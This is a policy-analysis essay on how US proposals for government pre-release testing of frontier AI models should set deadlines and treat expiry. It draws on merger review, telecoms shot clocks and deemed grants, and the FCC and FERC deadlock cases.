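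Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act would instead let AI companies ask agencies not to enforce particular rules against them, and agencies would have to review each request within 14 days, according to *Ted Cruz AI bill could let firms bribe Trump*. The article warns that the rush could make it harder for officials to weigh potential harms. An agency that enforces a rule can usually grant relief from it, so treating its silence as consent would be deemed approval in the full sense, giving the company an exemption from a rule already in force. A 14-day limit doesn't do this by itself, because the law would also have to say what happens when an agency misses it.

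### The objection that the rule fails when testers are busiest

Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, annotated OpenAI's blueprint provision by provision and criticized its expiry rule, arguing that the regime "binds least when capacity is thinnest". CAISI couldn't block a release under OpenAI's plan, so the duty to wait for its evaluation would be the only thing delaying one. If CAISI were too overloaded to finish by the deadline, that duty would end.

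OpenAI's proposal partly addresses this problem because the duty would not begin until CAISI was ready, so a weak CAISI would not be letting models through in its first years. But CAISI is far from ready. Khan reads the House draft as implying about $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times the budget that the Associated Press reported. She expects the main costs to be scarce experts and classified facilities, since running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one. Even after it was ready, CAISI could become overloaded within months if several staff resigned or four submissions arrived in the same week.

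Developers can influence when that happens. A company that wanted a light review could submit its model just after three competitors had submitted theirs. Submissions could also cluster this way without bad faith, since companies often answer each other's launches quickly. Approval by default also gives the industry less reason to want a well-funded tester, because an underfunded one no longer delays releases. OpenAI does ask Congress to fund CAISI properly, so this concern is about incentives, not OpenAI's intentions.

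The objection doesn't apply equally to every risk. Khan thinks publishing CAISI's findings, combined with liability for severe harm, would be workable for most of the framework. She considers this combination weakest for catastrophes, because a lawsuit can't undo a biological attack. But such severe risks are the reason for requiring the evaluation.

Khan suggests that Congress either fund CAISI to match its workload or choose another default, such as "a time-limited extension". An extension would help Kestrel, whose testers need only ten more days, but Khan doesn't specify what should happen when it ends. Gottheimer's bill allows one extension and then permits release. One extension helps with a single difficult model but may not help a tester with a backlog of several months.

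OpenAI wants federal law to replace state laws on the same frontier risks once the federal framework is in place. Khan also points out that Congress could cancel the state laws in a day, while CAISI's methods will take years to develop. If Congress canceled the state laws before the federal evaluation worked, developers would be free of the state duties in the meantime. OpenAI's text ties the replacement to a "comprehensive federal framework", so the problem would arise only if Congress assumed the framework was working once it was enacted.

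### The case for release at expiry

Khan accepts part of the case for OpenAI's rule, which avoids placing "a single government censor" between a company and its release. She regards that aim as legitimate.

If the law required a completed evaluation but set no deadline and gave CAISI no power to refuse, CAISI could still keep Kestrel off the market by not finishing the evaluation. It wouldn't have to find a fault, give a reason or defend its reasoning on appeal. CAISI would in practice have the veto that Congress had deliberately denied it, and its inaction would be harder to challenge than a licensing office's written refusal. Allowing release when the window expires prevents this. If CAISI should only advise, there must therefore be some limit on how long its advice can take.

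De Mooy's argument concerns the government as a whole. She says an undefined process depends on relationships and too often on politics. A default of release requires officials who want to restrict a model to act openly and give reasons, whereas an open-ended review lets them hold it back by saying nothing. She cites the summer's 19-day shutdown of Anthropic's models, which cut off universities, banks and other customers without warning. According to Axios, Anthropic had to negotiate their release with no established rules. The episode supports her call for published criteria more than it supports a deadline, because an export control order would have stopped the models under any review rule.

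OpenAI wants companies to remain free to share models with independent evaluators before or during CAISI's review. If CAISI doesn't finish testing a model in time, these evaluators could cover some of what it missed, though Khan doubts that enough qualified ones exist.

The consequences of expiry also depend on whether anyone can withdraw the model later. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill that WLRN includes in its survey, would require developers of advanced systems to maintain ways to suspend or shut them down. If Kestrel ran only on its developer's servers, such a mechanism could limit the harm from a problem found on April 7 to one week of use. It would do little for an open-weight model. An expiry rule could reasonably treat the two kinds of release differently, but none of the proposals in the table does so.

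The arguments for a default are more convincing for De Mooy's version than for OpenAI's. Both versions prevent an indefinite review and press the government to finish. But if early biological results looked alarming on March 29, De Mooy would allow a short, reasoned delay, while OpenAI would leave the decision to the company that wants to launch. OpenAI's rule protects developers from an evaluator that is stalling, but it also lets them launch when the evaluator has found something and needs another week to confirm it.

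### What the November elections changed

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and 56 of the 100 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice of candidate.

Any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and a member will have to introduce it again. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte had hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a December floor vote on a combined package. If that plan fails, any new attempt will come in a House whose schedule his party no longer controls. Trahan's support gives the bill a Democratic sponsor, but the new majority may want something stronger than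 reports and audits.

Warner's approach gains more because Democratic leaders will be able to give a bill like his time on the Senate floor. The objection in September stopped his bill without a vote on its merits. Democrats will still need 60 votes to end debate on most legislation, including at least four from Republicans if every Democrat agrees.

The president can then veto the bill. Trump dismissed the AI executives' calls for a slowdown in September and called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. On the December figures, the Democrats would need the votes of about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. A mandatory window therefore probably needs either Trump's consent or enough Republican votes to override him. His preference for voluntary schemes gives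 Republicans a reason to press for short deadlines and for letting developers release their models when the window expires.

The Democrats also haven't agreed on who should write the legislation. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker in January, declined in October to rule out a special House panel on AI. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against such a panel to protect their own authority. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen had backed a joint committee on AI, but he lost the contest for party leader to Chuck Schumer, who has not given his own position.

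Lau and colleagues think states may move faster than Congress. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and have taken full control of six more state governments. A state could write its own review window, but it would have to find its own testers and would lack access to the NSA's staff and classified information. Congress might also override the law by adopting the Great American AI Act's three-year ban on state rules about how companies build models.

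## When the clock starts and what stops it: merger review

The AI proposals give a number of days but little detail on what starts or interrupts the count. Merger law has had to settle both. In the United States and the European Union, companies planning a large merger must notify the authorities and wait before completing it, so that the authorities can check whether it would harm competition. The American rule closely resembles default release, while the European one is true deemed approval. In both systems, contested cases take far longer than one would expect from the statutory periods.

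### The American timetable

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act of 1976, merger filings go to two agencies, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. Neither agency licenses mergers, so an agency has to ask a court for an injunction to block one.

For most deals, the waiting period begins when both agencies have received complete filings from both companies, according to the FTC's *Getting in Sync with HSR Timing Considerations* (2017). If anything is missing, even the fee, the agencies can "bounce" the filing, and the waiting period doesn't start until the companies correct it. Under the HSR Act's text in the U.S. Code (2011), a company that can't supply an item can submit a partial filing, which can also start the clock if it includes a statement of reasons for the gaps. The regulations in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal rules, require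 this statement to explain why the company can't answer fully and which documents a full answer would have needed.

Leaving out a required document can delay a merger, even if the filing looked complete at first. JD Supra's *FTC Issues Three Important Reminders* quotes a warning that the FTC can reject the original filing if it discovers a missing document before the waiting period has expired. These documents are usually a company's own analyses of the deal's effect on competitors and market shares, which it might not want to hand over. According to *During the Initial Waiting Period*, a chapter in a legal handbook, the agencies may require a new 30-day wait even if they find important omitted documents after the first wait has ended.

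Suppose two software companies file on March 1. The agencies have until the end of March 31, the thirtieth day after filing, to ask for more information. If neither does, the companies may merge on April 1. The agencies don't send a letter confirming that the wait is over. The companies can ask for early termination, but both agencies must agree. The wait is 15 days for cash tender offers, in which a buyer offers shareholders cash for their stock.

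If an agency still has concerns, it has until the first wait expires to issue a second request, a demand for further documents and data. The second request stops the clock until both companies have "substantially" complied, and the Act doesn't limit how long this may take. In the example, the companies might need until September 1 to produce several million documents. They then certify compliance, which starts a further 30-day wait ending on October 1.

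Companies can petition a senior official who isn't directly responsible for the case if they find the second request too burdensome, or if the agency disputes that they have complied. After the second wait, only a federal court can extend the time, if it finds that the companies did not substantially comply. If the agency still objects on October 1, it must sue or let the deal close.

The agencies in this example had two 30-day review periods, but the companies waited seven months. Most of that time went to gathering documents.

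The right to merge also lapses if the companies don't complete the deal within a year after the waiting period ends. They must then file again and wait again. A filing expires after 18 months if the companies haven't complied with a second request. The FTC's reason is that filings should reflect current information. An AI rule might need a similar limit, because testers who examined Kestrel in March wouldn't know how much more it could do with software tools that appeared the following winter.

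### Refiling and timing agreements

Agency staff can reach the thirtieth day with one question outstanding. In a 2014 post, the FTC said they must then choose between issuing a second request, which is expensive for everyone, and letting the deal close, which may lose them the chance of an effective remedy. The companies can postpone that choice by withdrawing the filing and submitting it again, which gives the staff another 30 days. The FTC said the extra time sometimes made a second request unnecessary.

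The FTC's *Tips on Withdrawing and Refiling an HSR Premerger Notification Filing* (2025) limits this procedure. The buyer can refile without a new fee only once, within two business days, and only if the deal hasn't materially changed. The buyer must also update the form and supply new documents about the deal. If the software companies withdrew on March 31 and refiled on April 2, the first wait would end on May 2 instead of March 31.

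Companies can also agree to wait longer after complying with a second request. In the FTC's model timing agreement, they promise not to close for 60 to 90 days after compliance and to give 30 days' notice before closing. The FTC calls this range a benchmark and says complicated cases may need more than 90 days. The statutory waiting period still expires 30 days after compliance, and any further wait depends on the companies' promise. In the example, the Act would allow the companies to close on October 1, but they would have agreed to wait until a date between October 31 and November 30.

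A company has reasons to sign an agreement. According to the National Law Review, an agency without one will prepare as if it had to be in court within 30 days of compliance, and it won't consider settlement in the same way. In return for signing, the Justice Department may also agree to search fewer employees' files or hold fewer depositions, according to the law firm Morrison & Foerster (2026).

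Morrison & Foerster say the Justice Department's process had become so burdensome that more companies were complying with second requests without signing timing agreements, which left the agency only 30 days to read everything. In July 2026 the department published a new model agreement and said it would again focus its requests on the questions most likely to decide a case. The new agreement cuts the time companies promise to wait after complying from 90 days to 60.

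It also offers a faster option. The companies first produce a priority set of documents. The department then offers a meeting within 21 days and decides within another 14 days whether to close the case, narrow it or continue. These 35 days begin only after both companies certify that the priority documents are complete, and the model sets no deadline for negotiating or producing them, so the preparation could take longer than the review.

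This bargaining works because the agency can sue. An AI tester without the power to block a release, such as CAISI under OpenAI's blueprint, would have little to bargain with except the promise of a finished evaluation.

### The European timetable

The European Commission has more power than the American agencies. It can prohibit a merger without first persuading a court, and companies generally may not complete a deal covered by the EU Merger Regulation until the Commission clears it.

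The first stage, Phase I, lasts at most 25 working days. The count begins on the working day after the Commission receives a complete notification. The limit rises to 35 working days if the companies offer to fix a competition problem, for instance by selling a factory, or if a member state asks to take over the case.

If serious doubts remain, the Commission opens Phase II, which lasts 90 working days. If the companies offer remedies late in Phase II, it lasts 15 working days longer, and they can request or agree to extensions totaling up to 20 more. The longest regular Phase II is therefore 125 working days, about six months.

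Article 11 of the regulation lets the Commission request information, but an ordinary request doesn't stop the clock. If a company fails to answer in full, the Commission can issue a formal decision demanding the information, and the clock then stops until the missing material arrives. The Commission can stop the clock only when one of the merging companies is responsible for the problem, not because its own staff are busy. An American second request stops the clock even if the companies have answered every earlier question.

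Under Article 10(6), if the Commission doesn't decide within the time limit, the merger is treated as compatible with the common market and is therefore cleared. The Commission can avoid this in Phase I by opening Phase II, and in Phase II by deciding in time, so it has strong reasons to make sure the clock doesn't start too early.

This helps explain the long talks before notification. Companies usually send the Commission drafts and answer its questions before they file formally. If they filed too early, the Commission could declare the notification incomplete, and the 25 days wouldn't begin. The talks can help both sides, because the Commission learns about the market and the companies learn what it wants. But the time spent on them doesn't count towards the statutory limit.

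### Statutory and actual durations

The law firm Dechert tracks what it calls significant merger investigations, a small group that excludes routine clearances. The figures in the table come from its *DAMITT 2025 Review* (2026) and *DAMITT Q2 2026* (2026). Dechert counts from the announcement of a deal, so the figures include the time companies spend preparing to file.

| Cases | Statutory review time | Average duration |
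|---|---|---|
| US, concluded in 2025 | 30 days, then 30 after compliance | 12.3 months |
| US, concluded in first half of 2026 | 30 days, then 30 after compliance | 9.9 months |
| EU Phase I with remedies, 2025 | 35 working days | 11.9 months |
| EU Phase I with remedies, second quarter of 2026 | 35 working days | 7.8 months |
| EU Phase II, 2025 | 25 working days, then 90 before extensions | 15.5 months |

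In 2025, companies in the European Phase I cases spent an average of ten months in talks before notification. That leaves about two months of the total, close to the statutory limit of seven weeks. The Commission mostly kept to its formal deadline, and nearly all the delay came before that deadline applied.

In Phase II, by contrast, talks before notification took 8.4 months and the formal review 7.1 months. The Commission stopped the clock in both of that year's cases and agreed a voluntary extension in one. Two cases are too few to show a trend, and so are the two Phase I cases from 2026. Those two ran the full 35-day timetable without an extension, but the companies had notified the Commission roughly five months after signing. A year earlier, Dechert had found only one European case in which the companies withdrew and refiled. The tactic had been more common in 2023, when Dechert's *DAMITT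 Q3 2023* (2023) questioned whether the formal Phase I period suited deals that needed remedies.

A separate American count, Akin's *Transparency In Merger Enforcement* (2026), gives similar results, though it also includes investigations that ended without an agency announcement. It found that investigations averaged 9.1 months in the first half of 2026, down from more than 12 in 2025. Before 2015, the average was regularly under eight. The statutory periods didn't change over those years, so they can't explain the rise or the fall. Akin credits much of the recent drop to the Trump administration's efforts to speed up reviews. Both law firms note that many of the long 2025 cases began under the previous administration.

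These averages describe a small minority of mergers. In the 2025 fiscal year, the agencies issued 41 second requests among 1,944 reported transactions, or about 2 percent, according to A&O Shearman's *Filing volumes stabilize and consent decrees return*. In 90.3 percent of transactions, the waiting period expired without a preliminary investigation. Routine European cases are also fast, and the Commission used a simplified procedure for nearly 90 percent of its cases in 2025. Across the jurisdictions it surveyed in 2025, A&O Shearman's *Fast or slow lane* found that first-phase clearances took an average of 18 working days when unconditional and 66 when conditional.

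A 30-day period can therefore work well when most submissions raise no concerns. That may not be true of AI testing, because a rule for covered models would select the most capable systems, and a much larger share of them might need the AI equivalent of a second request. If half the models needed more time, a tester that planned its staffing around 30 days would soon have a backlog.

### The 2021 warning letters

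On August 3, 2021, Holly Vedova, the acting director of the FTC's Bureau of Competition, described "a tidal wave of merger filings" and announced a new standard letter for deals that the agency couldn't investigate fully in time. The letter told companies that the investigation remained open and that the FTC might later find the merger unlawful. Companies could still close their deals, but they would do so "at their own risk", as Steptoe's *The FTC Inserts More Uncertainty Into the HSR Review Process* (2021) reports.

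The letters didn't extend the waiting period. Mayer Brown (2021) advised that once the period had expired, the law didn't prohibit closing, even if the companies had received a letter. The letters also didn't create a new power to sue. The HSR Act already provided that an agency's failure to act "shall not bar any proceeding" against the merger at any time under other laws.

This is because the Act's waiting period only bars companies from closing until it expires. The Clayton Act, the antitrust law that contains the HSR rules, separately prohibits mergers that may substantially lessen competition. The agency doesn't rule on that question by staying silent, so it can still take the companies to court a year later. A completed American review also offers only limited protection. The Justice Department closed its review of Paramount Skydance's merger with Warner Bros. Discovery in 2026 after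 an eight-month investigation, and a coalition of state attorneys general then sued to block the merger.

In practice, companies had long been able to rely on expiry more than the statute suggests. Paul, Weiss' *FTC Now Sending Warning Letters When It Does Not Finish Merger Reviews* (2021) called challenges after closing "extremely rare" and said the letters did not in themselves add to the risk. In *Regarding the Announcement of Pre-Consummation Warning Letters* (2021), FTC commissioner Christine Wilson nevertheless said she was "gravely concerned" that the agency was gradually undermining the HSR framework. Her objection has some force, because if every late review ends with a warning, companies can no longer tell whether the agency has a real concern or just too many filings to review in time.

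An AI tester could send a similar letter when a window expires, telling Kestrel's developer on March 31 that the biological tests were unfinished and that the release was at the developer's own risk. Companies that merge after receiving an FTC letter risk a lawsuit under existing law, and a court might order the merged company to sell part of its business. The AI letter would need similar legal backing, such as liability for severe harm or a power to suspend a model. Without it, the letter would mostly inform customers and insurers, which could still be useful if the tester published it.

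Even with such a law, a late decision is harder to enforce. Merged companies are hard to separate because they share staff and customer lists, and an open-weight model is even harder to recall.

### What a complete AI submission would contain

The June order leaves the start of its window open, and a mandatory scheme couldn't do the same without inviting disputes over every deadline. A statute could use the HSR approach and start the window when the tester has everything on a fixed list. For a model such as Kestrel, the list might include:

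- the version the developer plans to release, with the safeguards and software tools that users will get
- the same model with its safeguards reduced or removed
- enough access to run the tests at the planned speed, or the weights and software to run the model on the tester's own computers
- the developer's own test results, including the methods and any tests it left unfinished
- a description of how the developer plans to release the model, and whether people will be able to download it
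- a record of changes still planned before release
- a statement of reasons for anything missing

Testers need both versions of the model, one to measure its abilities and the other to check its safeguards. The speed of access matters just as much. If Kestrel's tests need a million queries and the developer allows 20,000 a day, they will take at least 50 days. A submission should therefore count as complete only once the model runs on the agreed system at the agreed rate. Days spent installing it on classified computers would then not count against the window.

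If access then fails through the developer's fault, the European rule offers a sensible way to stop the clock. If Kestrel's connection broke for seven days in March, the window would end on April 6 instead of March 30. If the tester's own computers failed, the clock would keep running. This would protect the developer from a tester that stopped the clock whenever it fell behind, but a government equipment failure could leave a model partly untested.

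The tester should also have a time limit for deciding whether a submission is complete. Otherwise it could keep asking for one more document, and a 30-day window might never begin. A statute could give it five working days to name everything missing, after which the window would start. The statute could make an exception for material the developer had concealed, as the American agencies do when they reject a filing over a missing document.

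Even a clear list of required information will cause arguments. In early 2025 the American agencies introduced a much more demanding HSR form. PYMNTS reports that a federal court vacated it in 2026 and the agencies went back to the earlier one. Akin thinks the longer form probably added to total durations because companies needed more time to prepare it. A longer list for AI models would likewise give testers better information at the start of the review but delay that start. If the government published only the time from complete submission to decision, the figures would omit this delay, so the annual statistics that De Mooy proposes should also give the date on which the developer first approached the tester.

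### Whether a changed checkpoint should restart the clock

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at one point in its training. Developers often keep training while others test, so the checkpoint that testers receive may differ from the one that the public gets. A merger can also change during review, but the companies' lawyers can usually point to the clause that changed. A developer, however, may not know whether another week of training has made a model better at biology until someone tests it.

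Suppose the developer replaces Kestrel's checkpoint on March 21 with one that is better at writing code. If the window keeps running, the testers have ten days left, and some of their existing cyber results may no longer apply. A developer could exploit this by submitting a weak checkpoint early and swapping in a stronger one near the end. If the window restarts, it ends on April 19.

Restarting the clock after every change, however, could discourage developers from fixing problems before launch. Suppose the testers find on March 20 that users can easily get around Kestrel's safeguards, and the developer has a fix ready two days later. If applying it started a new 30-day window, the developer might wait until after launch. Instead of restarting the clock, the testers could repeat the safeguard tests and a small sample of the capability tests, since a fix to the safeguards can also affect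 capabilities.

Under the HSR rules, a deal that has changed materially can't use the free refiling. An AI rule could likewise restart the window only after a material change, which could mean further training meant to improve the model's abilities, access to powerful new tools, or a jump in the results of a short set of repeat tests. The developer would certify what it had changed, as a merging company certifies its filing, and would face a penalty for a false certificate.

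A simpler rule would tie the review to one checkpoint. The developer could keep training, but it could release only the version the testers had examined, plus any repairs they had checked. Kestrel's improved coding version would need its own submission. This would remove most arguments about what counts as a material change, but the model would already be a month behind the one in the laboratory when it launched.

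## The legal effect of silence: telecoms shot clocks and deemed grants

A company that wants to put up a mobile-phone tower in the United States usually needs permission from a city or county, and some local governments take a long time to answer. For most applications, federal law lets the company go to court if the answer is late. For certain changes to existing towers, the application is instead deemed approved, as a merger is when the European Commission misses its deadline.

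### From a reasonable period to a number of days

The Communications Act requires local governments to act on requests to build or modify wireless equipment "within a reasonable period of time". A company harmed by a failure to act has 30 days to sue, and the court must decide the case quickly. But the Act doesn't say how many days a review may take, so nobody could be sure when a slow review had become a failure to act and the 30 days to sue had begun.

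In 2009, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, ruled that 90 days was a reasonable time to review an application to add equipment to an existing structure, and 150 days for other applications (FCC, *Build America*, a 2025 proposal to change the siting rules). The industry calls these limits shot clocks, after the timer in basketball.

Two Texas cities, Arlington and San Antonio, argued that the FCC had no authority to interpret this part of the Act. In *City of Arlington v. FCC* (2013), the Supreme Court sided with the FCC, holding that courts should defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute even when the dispute is about the agency's own authority. The Court abandoned that kind of deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), though it left in place earlier rulings that relied on it. If an AI statute required testing within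 "a reasonable time" and CAISI interpreted that as 30 days, CAISI would have a weaker legal position than the FCC had. Congress would do better to set the deadline itself or expressly let an agency choose it.

In 2018 the FCC added shorter limits for small cells, compact antennas that companies often mount on street lights and other low structures.

| Application | Limit | If the local government is late |
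|---|---|---|
| Small cell on an existing structure | 60 days | The company can sue |
| Small cell on a new structure | 90 days | The company can sue |
| Larger equipment on an existing structure | 90 days | The company can sue |
| Other larger equipment, such as a new tower | 150 days | The company can sue |
| Qualifying change under Section 6409(a) | 60 days | Deemed approval |

The limits that lead to court are presumptions, so a city can try to show that a particular application needed longer.

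The clock starts when the company submits its application, even if the local government considers it incomplete. For most applications, the local government then has 30 days to identify anything missing, which stops the clock until the company supplies it. If the company's response still leaves gaps, the local government has ten days to object. The FCC's rule puts more pressure on the reviewer than American merger review does, because merger agencies can reject an incomplete filing before the waiting period begins. Under a similar AI rule, testers who didn't notice in time that Kestrel's developer had left out the version with reduced safeguards would lose the right to stop the clock.

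An agency can also meet the deadline by refusing an application, even if the refusal resolves very little. In *Extenet Systems v. City of Cambridge* (2020), the city rejected an application as incomplete on the last day of a review period that both sides had agreed to extend. The federal court found that the city had not breached the time limit. An AI authority with the power to refuse could do the same on day 30, unless the statute barred it from refusing over a missing item it should have named earlier.

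### What a company wins in court

When a city misses a small-cell deadline, the FCC presumes that the city has unlawfully prohibited wireless service. In 2018 the FCC expected that companies would have "a straightforward case" and that judges would usually grant an order against the city.

The results have been mixed. In 2022 a federal court in New York ordered the town of Colonie to approve AT&T's small cell immediately and issue all the permits. The next year, a federal court in California agreed that Berkeley had failed to act on a Verizon application in time, but it denied an immediate order and postponed deciding on a remedy until it had resolved another claim, which left Verizon still without a permit.

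The FCC decided against deemed grants, the telecoms term for deemed approval, in its 2018 order. It thought "there may be merit" in them but expected the new limits to reduce delay on their own, and said it might reconsider if they didn't. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted that explanation in 2020.

### The 60-day grant for existing towers

Section 6409(a) of the Spectrum Act of 2012 gives local governments much less choice over some changes to existing towers and base stations. They "may not deny, and shall approve" a request that doesn't substantially change the structure's physical dimensions, and FCC rules define in detail what counts as a substantial change. Congress wanted to speed up the reuse of existing structures.

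Under rules the FCC adopted in 2014, the local government has 60 days to approve a qualifying request. If it does nothing, the company can send written notice that the time has run out. The grant then takes effect, so everyone has a definite date. A local government that believes the request never qualified can still go to court.

A deemed grant takes less discretion away from the local government here than it would with a new tower. Congress already requires local governments to approve qualifying requests, so the reviewer only has to check whether a request qualifies. A new tower requires a judgment about its location, appearance and effect on the neighbors, and if silence counts as approval, nobody makes that judgment. Testing a frontier model is much more like reviewing a new tower, since the testers don't know in advance what the model can do.

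State law can be stricter still. In August 2025 the Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, decided a dispute between Tillman Infrastructure and Culpeper County, Virginia. It held that under a Virginia statute, a local government that misses the deadline loses its power to act. Even a refusal issued one day late therefore has no legal effect, whatever the reasons for it.

### Proposals to extend deemed grants

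In September 2025 the FCC asked whether its time limits were preventing unreasonable delay or whether it should reconsider deemed grants for the remaining wireless applications. It also asked what legal basis it would have for deemed grants. One possibility was that a long enough delay amounts to a ban on service, which the Communications Act forbids. The FCC would have to defend this reading without the deference it received in 2013.

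In *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (2025), the FCC's chairman gave two reasons for the wider reform of wireless permits: "one, it works; and two, it's necessary." CTIA, the wireless trade association, credits the 2018 reforms with 110 percent growth in small cells. That figure doesn't show how much the deadlines contributed, because the 2018 order also limited fees and demand for mobile data was rising fast.

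The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) asked for deemed grants under all the wireless siting time limits. It also asked for a 15-day limit for changes to existing sites that the company certifies as supporting public safety or network resilience. That would give a small planning office little time to spot a false certification.

The FCC took comments until December 31, 2025, and replies until January 15, 2026. Local governments asked for another 15 days, partly because of a federal holiday. The FCC (2026) refused, noting that federal holidays are predictable.

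The FCC has taken a milder approach to wired networks such as fiber. In June 2026 it planned to propose giving local governments four months to act on an application, after which it would presume that they had effectively prohibited service (Dreid, 2026, *FCC Considering 120-Day Deadline For Permit Approvals*). A provider could then challenge the delay at the FCC (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Industry, Local Governments Still Disagree Strongly on Permitting*), but would not automatically get a permit.

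The proposal was still pending in November. *ISPs, Cities Still Miles Apart on Permitting* (Neenan, 2026) reports that several large providers asked for 60 days in standard cases and 90 in complex ones. A group of cities and counties replied that the industry's complaints were few compared with the number of local governments in the country. USTelecom, a trade group, had told the FCC that one nationwide provider got the "vast majority" of its permits within 90 days. This suggests that a 90-day limit is realistic, but it also supports the cities' view that long delays are exceptions.

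A House bill with similar limits cleared its committee in December 2025 and then stalled, with Democrats opposed.

### Verizon's petition and the tied vote

The FCC is itself subject to a deemed-grant rule. A telephone company can petition the FCC not to apply certain rules to it, which is called forbearance. If the FCC doesn't deny the petition within the statutory period, the law treats it as granted.

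Verizon asked the FCC for forbearance from several rules on its broadband services. In March 2006 the FCC, which had one vacant seat, split two to two on a draft order that would have granted part of the petition and denied the rest. The review period expired, and the FCC announced in a press release that the petition had been granted "by operation of law". Verizon got everything it had asked for, which was more than the commissioners who supported the draft had voted to give it. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, described the outcome as part of a steady removal of rules from high-speed internet access.

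Sprint Nextel and other opponents went to the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that hears many challenges to federal agencies. They first argued that the tie had denied the petition, because a tied vote normally leaves things as they are. In *Sprint Nextel Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission*, Randolph (2007) rejected this argument for the court because the statute grants every petition that the FCC "does not deny", and a tie isn't a denial.

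The opponents then argued that the grant was arbitrary. Courts can set aside arbitrary agency action, but Randolph concluded that the FCC hadn't acted. In his words, "Congress, not the Commission, 'granted' Verizon's forbearance petition."

The court also had no official reasoning to examine. Judges normally check whether an agency's explanation supports its decision, and they send the case back if it doesn't. The commissioners had published individual statements, but none of them represented the FCC's view. The two who had voted for the draft had in any case explained why Verizon should get part of what it wanted.

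The opponents warned that the FCC could now avoid judicial review of any petition it wanted to grant by doing nothing. Randolph answered that this followed from the system Congress had designed, and that there was no sign of bad faith. He accepted that courts could not review "what may be the hardest cases", those difficult enough to split the commission evenly.

If the FCC itself decides to grant forbearance, outsiders can challenge the decision. The D.C. Circuit (2009) reviewed one such decision, which removed many rules on the dedicated lines that connect businesses to their local telephone company.

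### Electricity rates and the 2018 repair

The same problem arose at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale electricity rates. A utility that wants to change a rate must give 60 days' notice, and the new rate then takes effect unless FERC intervenes. FERC can still examine the rate afterwards under a separate section of the law, but customers pay it in the meantime.

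In February 2014 ISO New England, which runs the region's electricity markets, held an auction in which power plants sold a promise to be available three years later. There was too little competition, and the region's capacity costs rose from about $1.2 billion to about $3 billion over one year. Public Citizen, a consumer group, and the state of Connecticut objected that sellers had used market power to raise the price. The four commissioners of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission split evenly on whether to approve the rates or hold a hearing, so the rates took effect by default in September.

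In *Public Citizen, Inc. v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, Public Citizen argued that FERC's deadlock effectively rejected its challenge. Brown (2016) followed the Verizon ruling and held that the D.C. Circuit could not review the deadlock. FERC's chair had believed that FERC lacked authority to assess the rates if the auction had followed rules FERC had already approved. Brown called this view "questionable at best" but had no power to decide whether it was wrong.

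Brown compared the electricity law with two statutes that let courts review an agency's silence. If the Interior Secretary doesn't act on a gaming agreement between a tribe and a state within 45 days, the law treats the agreement as approved, "but only to the extent" that it complies with the gaming act. An earlier ruling had held that this limit requires the secretary to reject an unlawful agreement. Election law lets people sue when the Federal Election Commission fails to act on their complaints. If the commission deadlocks on a complaint, courts treat the statements of the commissioners who voted to dismiss it as the commission's reasons.

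Congress amended the electricity law in 2018. The House had passed an earlier version, the Fair RATES Act, in January 2017, according to the law firm Akin Gump. The amendment, Section 205(g), treats FERC's silence as an order accepting the rate if the 60 days expire because the commissioners are split two to two or because FERC lacks a quorum. Each commissioner must then put a written explanation on the record. An opponent can ask FERC to reconsider, and can go to court if the deadlock or lack of a quorum prevents an answer within 30 days, according to the text on govinfo, the government's publications site.

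The first court test involved PJM, a grid manager that serves about 50 million people. In July 2021 PJM filed a change that would subject fewer state-subsidized power plants to a minimum price in its capacity auctions. FERC's commissioners split two to two again, and the change took effect in September. The two commissioners who supported it explained why in an 86-page joint statement.

Associations of power generators argued that a divided commission has no reasons of its own, so a court would have to find any rate approved this way arbitrary. James Danly, one of the commissioners who had opposed the change, similarly wrote in *Statement of Commissioner James P. Danly* that nothing in Section 205(g) lets individual commissioners' statements serve as the agency's reasoning on appeal.

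The Third Circuit rejected the generators' argument in *PJM Power Providers Group v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2023), because accepting it would have let anyone who disliked such a rate cancel it just by suing. The judges considered all four commissioners' statements and applied the same deferential standard as for an order with majority support. They found the joint statement adequate and let the change stand.

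The generators lost, but unlike Public Citizen they got a ruling on the substance of their complaint, more than two years after the change took effect. The repair, section 205(g), also applies only to a tie or a missing quorum. If five commissioners ran out of time, its wording would not make their silence an order.

### What an AI statute would need

An AI tester is much more likely to run out of time than to deadlock. CAISI has no panel of voting commissioners, so if it missed a deadline, nobody would have to write statements like those in the PJM case. If Kestrel went on sale under default release before its biological tests were finished, a court following the Verizon ruling might well find no agency action to review.

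Congress could first require the tester to document any unfinished review by the last day of the window. The record would list the completed and outstanding tests, any preliminary results, the exact version of the model, and how many days the tester had lost and why. Dangerous details could go into a classified annex, but the public part should identify the unfinished tests.

A named official should then explain the missed deadline. For Kestrel, the head of CAISI would have to say why the biological work was late, whether CAISI had asked for more time, and whether the early results were worrying enough to alert an agency with the power to suspend the model. Congress should apply this duty to every missed deadline, including one caused by a staff shortage, to avoid the gap in Section 205(g). The explanation should also be short, because an overloaded tester that had to produce 86 pages each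 time would fall further behind on the next model.

The right to challenge depends on the type of expiry rule. Under deemed approval, Congress could copy the electricity law and treat silence as an order, which a court could then cancel. Under default release, there would be no approval to cancel, but a court could order the tester to finish by a certain date, or order an agency that can suspend the model to decide whether to do so. The tribal gaming law suggests another safeguard, which is to allow release at expiry only if the developer has met its own obligations. A company that hid test results would then gain nothing from the tester's silence.

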